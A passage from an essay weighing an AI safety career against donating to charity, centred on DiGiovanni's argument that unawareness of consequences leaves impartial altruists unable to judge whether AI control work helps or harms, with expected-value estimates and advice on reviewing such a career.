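1. To prefer joining for the sake of everyone's good, you need grounds to expect that an ideal version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no grounds to expect that verdict, or the opposite one, or a tie.
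3. Your understanding is that coarse, partly because there are important consequences you have never thought of.

So impartial concern for others gives you no reason either to join or to donate instead. You can still care about honesty or compassion and choose on that basis, and DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

He also doesn't say that the two careers are equally good. If they were, the chance to save one extra life while working in AI safety would settle the choice, but it wouldn't if the careers can't be compared.

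DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers AI control, which means finding ways to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He supposes that this work could do anything from lowering the chance of a lasting AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1 point. He says these numbers are made up.

The work cuts the risk by half a point if you give the two ends equal weight, but raises it by a quarter of a point if you give the bad end three quarters of the weight. DiGiovanni sees no reason to prefer one weighting to the other, and would call the work better than doing nothing only if it cut the risk under every weighting the evidence allows.

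According to DiGiovanni, an intervention must aim at a result that really is better and achieve it without doing greater harm elsewhere. He thinks AI control may fail on both counts. A future run by humans might not be better than one run by AIs, given how cruel the humans could be. And even if control work makes a takeover less likely, it could make companies complacent or increase the risk of a war between great powers.

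Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. The donor, who saves a life for every $5,000, saves twenty times as many per $100, so ruling out such a low figure isn't enough to justify choosing the career over the charities. DiGiovanni replies that they understate how easily such work could backfire.

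Another answer is that the unknown effects cancel out, because you have no idea whether they do good or harm. DiGiovanni objects that this ignorance doesn't make the good and the harm exactly equal. If you discover a new way for your work to do harm, you should probably expect to find others like it, so the two no longer cancel. One forum commenter replied that if you can learn from the discovery which way your estimate was wrong, you can correct it, and then you are no longer clueless. This works if you know roughly how far to correct it, but DiGiovanni argues that you don't.

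If the argument for working on AI safety counts only people alive today, it doesn't require you to compare human and machine civilizations over billions of years, because an outcome in which everyone dies is clearly bad for the people who die. It therefore passes DiGiovanni's first test. It still has to pass the second, which requires you to know whether your work makes those deaths more or less likely.

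### Whether evidence breaks the symmetry

Defenders of the career can reply that they have evidence that a person choosing among gods lacks. People can find out who uses a piece of research and what it does to a system's behaviour, but nobody has seen a god reward or punish believers. Exactly equal chances of helping and harming would be a strange coincidence. Lewis holds that judgement only slightly better than chance is enough to compare two actions.

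This does show that the parallel with Pascal is imperfect, but evidence can also make harm more credible. Safety techniques that help a company sell its product exist, whereas the god who punishes his own followers is a philosopher's invention.

DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand the causes well and have often succeeded in similar cases. Aviation safety meets both conditions. More people chose to fly because planes became safer, just as companies may deploy more AI if it becomes safer. But investigators could see from the falling accident rate that their work was helping, and AI safety has no comparable record.

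There is better evidence about particular kinds of work than about the field as a whole. The commercial mechanism clearly applies to results that a company would pay for because they improve a product, and mostly doesn't apply to results that could only be used to show outsiders that a system is dangerous. Theory is less commercial, but it could still do harm. An abstract idea might be the last thing a nearly finished and still dangerous system needs to be worth selling, and companies would be less likely to have found that idea by themselves.

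How much evidence you need depends on your attitude to risk. If you have a one in a million chance of changing the outcome, and good reason to think that 60% of such changes would help rather than harm, then in expectation you avert a fifth of a microdoom. That is 1,600 lives, ten times what the donor saves. This is enough for someone who goes by expected value, but not for someone who is even slightly cautious about doing harm themselves. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's standard would first ask why 60% is a better estimate than 45%.

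### Finding out before and after you join

Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it. He considers this more important than adjusting the numbers in a model. Someone thinking of joining could start with a specific job and ask who would use the results, whether those people would otherwise have waited, and whether the work would still be useful if its main idea turned out to be wrong. They would do well to put these questions to someone who thinks the job is harmful, as well as to the people offering it.

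Some of the uncertainty will go away only once you have started. Suppose there is a 60% chance that your kind of work would avert 5 microdooms over forty years and a 40% chance that it would add 5. If you never check, the career averts one microdoom in expectation. If you review it after four years, and leave if it seems to be doing harm, the career is worth much more:

| How well you can tell after four years | Microdooms averted | Present lives |
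|---|---|---|
| You never check | 1.0 | 8,000 |
| You are right 80% of the time | 1.9 | 15,200 |
| You are always right | 2.8 | 22,400 |

This assumes the harm builds up steadily and stops when you leave. But people can still use a method you published after you've left, so it makes sense to think hardest about steps you can't take back.

The review also has to be honest. One forum commenter who had spent a lot of time on AI safety suspected that people like him were biased towards believing that the work does good. Another disputed the common argument that the field should carry on while it is unsure because research is easier to stop than to start. He said it can be very hard to stop something once people earn a living from it. A person who will find a reason to stay whatever happens gains nothing from the review and remains in the first row of the table. You can guard against this by writing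 down, before you start, what would make you leave. For example, you might leave if a company used your results to bring a release forward, or if officials cited your work as proof of safety when you had claimed much less. Someone whose income doesn't depend on the answer could then judge whether it has happened.
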